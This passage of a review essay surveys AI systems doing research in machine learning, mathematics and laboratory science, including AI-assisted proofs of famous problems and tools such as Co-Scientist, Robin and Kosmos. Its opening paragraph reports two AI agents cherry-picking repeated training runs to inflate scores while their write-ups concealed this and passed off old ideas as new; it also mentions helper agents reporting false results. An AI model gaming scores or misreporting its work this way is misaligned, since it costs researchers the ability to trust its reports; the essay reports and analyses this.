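Both agents' write-ups suggested that they had succeeded, but the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and picked the better results. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented old ideas as new.

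These overstatements make checking more work, because people have to inspect every result before they can use it. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations, and the main agent corrected the false results that its helper agents sometimes reported. An agent may have more reason to manipulate its results when it has to beat a score than when it can publish a negative finding, but two small studies are not enough to establish this.

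InnovationEval seems to contradict Anthropic's results, since its agents also had a score to improve, but one difference is the human work the agents were compared with. Anthropic's agents had to beat a week of tuning or a single untested idea, while Epoch's had to match a finished invention. Epoch's comparison is harsh because researchers publish the methods that work. A human team with the same time and equipment might also have failed to invent something as good as SDPO.

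Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while it was completing the study. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it never named the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several poor results. Remembering a method and inventing it can produce the same code, so these scores can't show whether either model would have invented SDPO. Epoch will need a newer human method to test invention in newer models. Neither model matched the original result, and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye's colleagues gave it the paper to read, so knowing an idea is not enough to reproduce its results.

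### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Another way to rule out memory is to test models on invented facts. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five simulated worlds for this purpose, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tested whether language models could find the rules through experiments.

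Their system, Albert, divides the work among several agents. One makes initial observations, another proposes competing hypotheses, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment with simulated instruments. They repeat the cycle until the agent in charge submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and there were some rules that no model found. Newer models generally did much better than older ones. A model could not have learned these rules from text about the real world, so the results count against the strongest version of the view that language models can only repeat what they have read.

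The scoring is generous because Rowstron and Chadha counted the best of three attempts in each world and did not deduct points for false rules. The worlds are also simpler than nature, since the agents can observe everything and have only a handful of rules to find. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, a second version of the report, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) also ask whether using models to help build such worlds could make the worlds easier for models to solve.

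In a second test, the agents mixed 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. The measurements contained random errors, and experiments after the first 15 lowered the score to reflect their cost in a real laboratory. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Running as many experiments as Gemini 3.1 did is practical in a simulation but would be expensive in a laboratory where each one takes a week.

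### How far the results reach

The AI Scientist's three manuscripts, Trehan and Chopra's four projects, the two shadow evaluations and InnovationEval's one method add up to only ten projects. All ten were in machine learning, where agents can run whole experiments on a computer. The results may therefore overstate how well agents would do in fields that need physical experiments, and they provide little evidence about research that depends mainly on argument or on interpreting documents.

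The models are also improving quickly. Clark's *Automating AI Research* collects results from scored tasks up to spring 2026. In one of Anthropic's tests, models rewrite the code that trains a small language model to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People were still ahead in PostTrainBench, where agents train small models to do better on standard tests. The best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions trained by AI companies' own researchers.

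No comparable series exists for open-ended research, so it is much harder to estimate how fast agents are improving at it. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents wrote better papers when the model could reason at length before acting, but the same basic failures remained. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had successors when Epoch published its results in October 2026.

It is also unclear how much agents' weakness in open-ended work will matter. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that AI systems can yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that AI research mostly advances through methodical engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. If so, agents could speed up the field considerably while people supplied the occasional new idea. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.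 Clark's argument is strongest for AI research, where computers can measure much of the progress within hours, and weaker for sciences in which deciding what to measure can take years.

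## AI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted how many famous problems on Wikipedia's list people had solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, they solved about three a year, none with a language model. In 2026, they had solved 13 by the end of November, all with a language model. Three of the 13 were not yet on the list, and one is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which no proof can establish. The ten on the list are still more than three times the usual yearly number.

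### Fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A proof of blowup counts as a solution even if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

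OpenAI announced a blowup of this kind on 8 September 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that the agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. The agents produced roughly 100 billion words in the process. By one outside estimate, the work would cost a customer several million to ten million dollars, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

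The general approach came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing blowups with rough forces, which the prize does not allow. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains, one starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then one adds a finer ripple to that. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time if they shorten quickly enough, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

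### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the same approach for about a year as a personal project, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. By mid-August they had achieved blowup with smooth forces for two related systems, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They posted these results the day before OpenAI's announcement.

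Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. He argues that nobody who gave a model only the problem statement would arrive at the forced version within days, since hardly anyone else was working on it. He had also put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

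Scientific American reported that OpenAI denies the allegations and says an investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. On its published page, OpenAI credits the two men with concurrent work on the Euler equations and offers to recognise their priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggests that a company would not usually make such an offer if it thought the complaint baseless. The offer is weak evidence about where the Navier–Stokes idea came from, because it covers only the Euler result, which the two men had posted first.

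The dispute affects how much credit both the people and the AI models deserve. Someone who learns that experts are close to solving a problem by a particular route has a large advantage, even without seeing their work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

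*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore establishes the theorem but does not show that the 166-page written argument, which is the version people would learn from, is correct.

### Blowup without a force

Many experts had imagined the problem without an outside force, so some saw OpenAI's solution as a loophole. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed that objection by proving blowup with no force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. They relied heavily on AI for both proofs, which also have Lean versions.

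In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that experts had thought the strategy used for Navier–Stokes might work. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats a pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao considers the Euler paper readable, but the Navier–Stokes paper still needs a proper write-up.

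### Three results in computer science

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a Lean version. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by choosing a colour for one variable and following the rules. The conjecture says that the puzzles become very hard when a few rules have to be broken, and that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles where 99 percent of the rules can hold from puzzles where at most 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

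This sets limits on many practical calculations. For example, suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A 1990s method always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her statement is the clearest expert testimony among these cases that an AI system had a new idea.

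On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP itself is still open. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a large table, both have an enormous number of terms. The minus signs allow shortcuts for the determinant, but the proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs have Lean versions.

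The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the number of links without making random choices, which earlier methods needed to reach that speed. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra). Their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify the work before posting it.

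### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these zeros lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, if true, sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error is at most about 550.

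In an earlier, unsuccessful attempt in the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty helper agents. It proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from about 42 percent, but not that all of them do. Scientific American wrote in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao suggested in October that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

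On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis, which gives similar control over primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. Alpöge chose the problem himself and had been preparing to work on it since he was a student. He dates the first steps of the argument to 6 October.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler, related problem. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

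Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros. The new proof imitates repeated zeros by applying an operation called a theta lift many times in a row. Alpöge says that he found the simplified setting that suggested this approach, and that Claude proposed how many lifts to apply and then went far beyond what he could do alone.

#### Discovery and training

One expert working with an AI system found the proof in months, on a problem that had been open for 167 years. Nobody has published the cost of the computing. The proof depends on a great deal of earlier human work. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of deep connections between number theory and other areas. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Its novelty seems to lie in how it combines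 known tools, though this judgement could change as people read more of it.

Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. In Benjamin Jones's model, an innovator needs colleagues who have the knowledge he lacks, but here the AI supplied it. Alpöge could therefore make the discovery without further training, but anyone who wants to follow the proof still needs as much as before, because it draws on more fields than most specialists know.

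#### Checking in a day

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out eight days earlier:

1. *Is the formal statement correct?* Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
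2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
4. *Could a bug in Lean have let a false step through?* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

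Gonthier's team took five years to formalise the four-colour theorem. In this case a machine wrote the formal proof, so checking took little effort for the author as well as for everyone else.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis in ordinary prose and without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

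#### Comprehension

The Lean proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge also generated a version in ordinary mathematical language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he judged it unreadable. He published only the code and a four-page note. Pagel wrote ten days later that nobody had read the 17 million lines.

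Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and passed six checkers. It is less than half a percent of the original length and not much longer than the 60,000-line proof of the four-colour theorem. The original length therefore made the proof seem harder to understand than it is, although even 76,000 lines of code can be incomprehensible to people.

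Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has also written a guide for human readers with the help of three AI tools. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but proves none of them. Readers can follow the outline but have to rely on the Lean code for the central part.

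Mathematicians have also begun teaching the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute's prize rules require a proof to be broadly accepted as well as correct.

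Smaller proofs have become readable sooner. In August, Alpöge announced another result in a paper of nearly 100 pages that he wrote using Claude. One expert complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper was so badly written that checking it would take a while. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had already written a note that streamlined and clarified the argument.

### How mathematicians describe the change

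Some mathematicians describe AI's success at proving theorems as a loss. After the first Navier–Stokes result, Scott Aaronson wrote that people were "forevermore dethroned" as the world's main provers of theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk Ken Ono gave at Berkeley two days after that result was announced. Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and researchers that their profession might not survive, and they responded with anger and frustration.

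Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the Riemann proof to "Move 37", an unexpected move that an AI system played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison with Go fits the contest between people and machines better than it fits mathematics itself, because mathematicians, unlike Go players, also have to decide what to work on next.

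More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration on 11 September arguing that AI companies harm mathematics when they use its problems as benchmarks. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had argued that solving the problem about the fluid equations would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well the equations work in practice. He argued that a solution would be valuable mainly for leading to further progress in the field, and that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem for that purpose.

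The unforced result shows that work on the problem continued after the forced one. This only partly answers Tao, because AI did much of the work on the unforced result too, and the paper still needs rewriting. It will take longer to find out whether either proof leads to new methods that people can use.

Other mathematicians are more concerned about the work that follows a proof. Idrissi uses language models often but finds that they explain mathematics poorly, with paragraphs on elementary details and the key point hidden in a phrase. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) expects people to spend a great deal of time finding the useful results, connecting them and explaining them. In October, after a proof in number theory that certain troublesome zeros do not exist, Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) invited people to use AI to understand such arguments better.

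### Agents that chose their own problems

In all the cases above, the problem was well known before any machine worked on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, instead let their agents pick their own questions within a given scope, which could be one topic or a whole field. They supplied papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result, and the agents verified results by proof or computation where possible.

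Within weeks they had produced a large collection of notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area they proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has carried out. Most of the work came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

The two researchers' earlier tools had kept them closely involved and had never produced anything worth judging. They think their supervision mostly made the agents stop and wait. However, the models had also improved in the meantime, so this was not a controlled comparison.

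They had reviewed only part of the output when they released it, and estimated that reviewing all of it would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a proof assistant confirmed several results. But they do not claim that everything is correct or new, so the experiment does not yet provide a success rate. Some results may also be correct and new but not worth having. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues were stricter because experts who knew the question judged complete papers. The experts rejected the papers, but the agents in those evaluations used older models.

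The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can generate plausible theoretical work than that they can set a good research agenda. It also shows the work of checking growing as results become easier to produce, since even the people who ran the agents could not keep up with their output.

### Why mathematics suits machines

An AI agent can test mathematical ideas on a computer, without laboratory experiments or clinical trials. It can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, and most of what it needs to know is already in writing. Sometimes a result can be checked almost immediately. In July, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim that certain formulas can always be reversed. A single counterexample disproves the conjecture, and anyone can verify one by direct calculation. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with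 a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that the model produced the counterexample on a Sunday and others had verified it by the next morning.

Formal proofs make longer arguments easier to check, but only when the formal statement is right. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another case, the theorem was true only because the class of objects it referred to contained nothing but zero. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had already vetted the statement. A researcher who invents a new concept has no vetted definition to rely on, so checking is likely to take more work for new theories than for famous problems.

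Famous successes are also weak evidence of how often AI systems fail, because companies decide which results to announce. Readers can't calculate a success rate from the 377 results OpenAI released in October without knowing how many problems it attempted. One project that counted its attempts covered 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Its system flagged 212 candidate solutions, and people graded 200 of them. Of those 200, only 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, and most of the 13 were rediscoveries.

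*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that it was reasonable to wonder earlier whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI, so nobody could have picked it afterwards for turning out to be easy.

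A famous problem comes with a precise statement, decades of partial results and general agreement that it matters. A system that solves one has not had to decide what is worth proving or when to drop a line of work. Idrissi says that in his own use he has seen little evidence that the models can build a theory over a long period or choose which results to organise a paper around.

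## AI results in the laboratory sciences

In biology and chemistry, AI systems have so far produced many hypotheses but far fewer laboratory results, most of them preliminary. Well before language models, researchers had shown that a new hypothesis can come from published papers alone and that a robot can test a hypothesis.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that papers on the syndrome described patients with unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that constricted too readily. A separate set of papers reported that fish oil thins the blood, reduces clumping and makes vessels less likely to constrict. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he proposed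 that fish oil might help these patients.

The two sets of papers rarely cited each other, so a specialist in either subject was unlikely to see the connection. Benjamin Jones's model assumes that innovators can find the colleagues they need, but here nobody knew that the two groups needed each other.

Swanson reasoned that if one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B matters in disease C, then A may affect C. A small randomised trial in 1989 partly supported his proposal that fish oil may help people with Raynaud's. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not in those who also had another disease.

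The method can produce hypotheses without any experiment, but it produces far too many, because most substances affect something that matters in some disease. Most of these links turn out not to be useful, so someone still has to choose which ones deserve a trial.

### A robot that tested its own hypotheses

Ross King and colleagues described the robot scientist Adam in *Science* in 2009. Biologists knew that yeast cells carry out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produce the enzymes responsible, and Adam looked for those genes. Its software contained a logical model of yeast metabolism, and it proposed candidates by searching for yeast genes that resembled known genes for the same enzymes in other organisms.

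The robot then grew strains of yeast that each lacked a candidate gene. It added chemicals that should change a strain's growth if the hypothesis was right, and measured the growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the growth data supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. People had built the model and supplied the strains, and they later confirmed some of the conclusions by hand with more direct tests.

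King and colleagues searched the literature and found strong published evidence for six of Adam's 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those questions as open because its database was incomplete. The novelty of results from most later systems has also been questioned.

### From a question to a ranked list

Google's Co-Scientist automates the reading that Swanson did and tries to solve the problem of choosing. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of agents built on the Gemini model, which work roughly as follows:

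1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent divides it into tasks.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. Another agent groups similar ones so that the search stays broad.
3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates, and gives each an Elo rating. This is the system chess players use, in which a win against a strong opponent earns more points than a win against a weak one.
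5. An evolution agent combines and refines the leading hypotheses, which then re-enter the tournament.
6. A final agent draws lessons from the debates and writes a proposal, and scientists decide what to test.

Most of the computing goes into checking claims against papers and databases of proteins and drug-like chemicals. These checks can catch an invented fact or a contradiction, but they cannot show that an untested hypothesis is true. A high rating means only that a language model judged the hypothesis better than the others it was compared with.

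### Drugs for liver scarring

The most detailed public test of Co-Scientist concerns liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked it for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the genes themselves. The system proposed three drug targets. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the study, chose two others after reading the literature.

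The researchers tested the drugs on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. They added each drug along with a protein that triggers scarring, and used a fluorescent marker to track the cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars. Drugs aimed at two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked fibrosis, but neither of Peltz's choices did. The drug aimed at Co-Scientist's third target also failed and was toxic to the cells.

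The comparison is very small, with two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeding and neither of the other two. If two of the five targets were good and Co-Scientist had picked three at random, it would have had a 30 percent chance of picking both. The result shows that the system can suggest targets worth testing, but it is only weak evidence that the system chooses better than an expert.

The best candidate was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that it blocked 91 percent of a damage response that can drive scarring. In the study itself, this figure refers to changes in how accessible genes are inside the cell, not the amount of scar tissue. A drug that directly blocks the known scarring signal prevented all of those changes.

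Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it reduced the activity of scar-forming liver cells in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. In March 2025, the month after Google first announced the results, New Scientist had quoted a biotechnology researcher who said that the drugs' anti-fibrotic effects were already well established. The test in miniature human livers and the evidence about how the drug works are newer than the idea of using it for liver fibrosis.

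The experiment also reproduced only part of the disease. The miniature livers had no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease, and they received each drug at the same time as the signal that causes scarring. Most patients already have scarring when they seek treatment, so a drug would have to stop or reverse it.

### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished answer

Another test of Co-Scientist used a question its human partners had already answered. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They found that the DNA gets into new species by using tails from different viruses. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same explanation first after two days.

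The system could not have read the unpublished result, but according to New Scientist it had received a 2023 paper in which the same group reported that this DNA takes viral tails to spread. The remaining step was to recognize that the tails could come from many different viruses. Penadés said that the pieces were all in print and that the system had put them together. This resembles Swanson's discovery, except that the people who chose the question already knew the answer.

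Co-Scientist also proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in laboratory dishes. The drugs still need rigorous animal and clinical studies, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the published paper.

### Robin and an eye disease

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses experimental data and uses them to decide what to try next. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally clears away material shed by the light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed drugs to increase this activity.

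Scientists tested the drugs on cells and sent back the measurements. Robin analysed the measurements and suggested another round of tests, which identified ripasudil as the most effective drug tested. Doctors already use ripasudil for other eye conditions. It is one of the ROCK inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps control a cell's shape and movement.

Robin also proposed measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that the measurements pointed to ABCA1, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, as a possible explanation and a new target. Ghareeb's *Robin* (2026) says the work published in *Nature* also includes tests on retinal cells taken directly from human tissue.

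Robin produced the hypotheses, analyses and figures, while people did the laboratory work. The preprint *Robin* (2025) reports that the data agent relied heavily on carefully written instructions from experts to analyse the data reliably.

Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. The preprint claims only that Robin was first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on clearing debris. This novelty is narrow, though many useful medical ideas are no broader. Tests on cells in a dish also cannot show whether the drug would preserve patients' sight.

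Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both groups presented largely straightforward hypotheses that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. Such hypotheses suit a system that can search many papers, because the drugs already exist and much of the evidence about them has been published. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. These models were old by the time the papers came out in May 2026, so little can be learned from the results about the limits of current models.

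### Kosmos and data that people had already collected

Kosmos works on existing data, so it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released it in November 2025. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad goal. Many agents then analyse the data and search the literature in parallel for up to 12 hours, recording their findings in a shared summary that guides the next round. In an average run, the agents write about 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

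*Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025), a preprint, describes seven discoveries by the AI system of the same name. Three matched findings that people had already made, in manuscripts that the system did not open during its runs. These three are closer to replications than to discoveries, but they are good evidence that the system can reach a correct conclusion from raw data.

Mitchener and colleagues present the other four as new. In one, Kosmos analysed gene activity in ageing mice, in neurons from a brain region that Alzheimer's disease damages early. It found that genes for a group of proteins called flippases became less active with age. Flippases keep a certain molecule on the inside of a cell's outer membrane. When that molecule appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos therefore suggested that fewer flippases might leave old neurons open to attack. Confirming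 this chain of events requires an experiment on living cells, because data on gene activity can only suggest it.

Scientists graded 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79 percent of them accurate. They judged about 86 percent of the statements about data analysis accurate and 82 percent of those about the literature, but only 58 percent of those that interpreted the findings.

### Designing proteins

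On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports that general-purpose language models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this work. The aim was to make proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models helped supply the proteins' chemical sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the figure reflects the models' combined performance rather than GPT-6.2's alone.

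Whether an 11 percent success rate is good depends on the target. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProteo, a specialised design system, had success rates between 9 and 88 percent on seven targets. OpenAI's result is near the bottom of that range, although the two sets of targets differ. It is still surprising that a general model did this well.

A low success rate matters less here than it would in a clinical trial. Laboratories can test many small proteins side by side, so a rate of nine designs for each one that binds is acceptable. But binding is an early step, and a useful drug also has to change what its target does, avoid binding to other proteins and survive in the body.

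### Where the time goes

Experiments usually limit how quickly these projects can finish, because cells need time to grow and instruments are often busy. *ChemWorld* (2026) lists samples, access to instruments and the wait for results as the main limits on repeating chemical experiments under matched conditions. Simulation can avoid these limits only where it is accurate, and in *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) a language model given only a description of the task differed from real laboratory records on 41 percent of requests.

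Experiments are also harder to interpret than computer output. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the conditions a system requests, those that occur and those its instruments record. Suppose a robot sets a vessel to 80°C, but the liquid reaches only 74°C and a badly placed sensor shows 79°C. If the reaction fails, an AI system may reject a recipe that would have worked at 80°C. The failed attempt also uses up the sample, whereas an agent can correct faulty code and run it again.

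Xu and colleagues recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. A robotic laboratory can double the number of experiments it runs without confirming any more claims.

Laboratory work is also hard to automate because some of it depends on tacit skill. A person who has grown a cell line for years may notice that a culture looks unhealthy before any measurement shows it. Robots do best when engineers have reduced the work to a few standard movements. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that some automated laboratories connect their instruments well but can handle only a narrow range of tasks, while more dexterous ones are hard to connect to an agent.

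Hypotheses take longest to test in medicine. Guan and colleagues note that many treatments for liver fibrosis looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients because they were unsafe or ineffective. Repurposing an approved drug saves time because doctors already know its doses and side effects, but a risk that is acceptable for a few months of cancer treatment may not be for years of treating a liver disease. If a disease develops slowly, a trial has to last long enough for untreated patients to get worse, even if an AI system produced the hypothesis quickly.

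### What it takes to check a result

The robotic laboratory A-Lab shows how a real measurement can support a false claim. In 2023, its developers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their colleagues reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic materials it attempted over 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

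Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had found no new materials. Many of the products appeared to be known compounds in which two elements share the same positions at random. The robots had carried out the syntheses, but the program that interpreted the data treated the arrangement as orderly and so reported these compounds as new. In January 2026 the developers published a correction that revised their claims about novelty and about which syntheses had worked.

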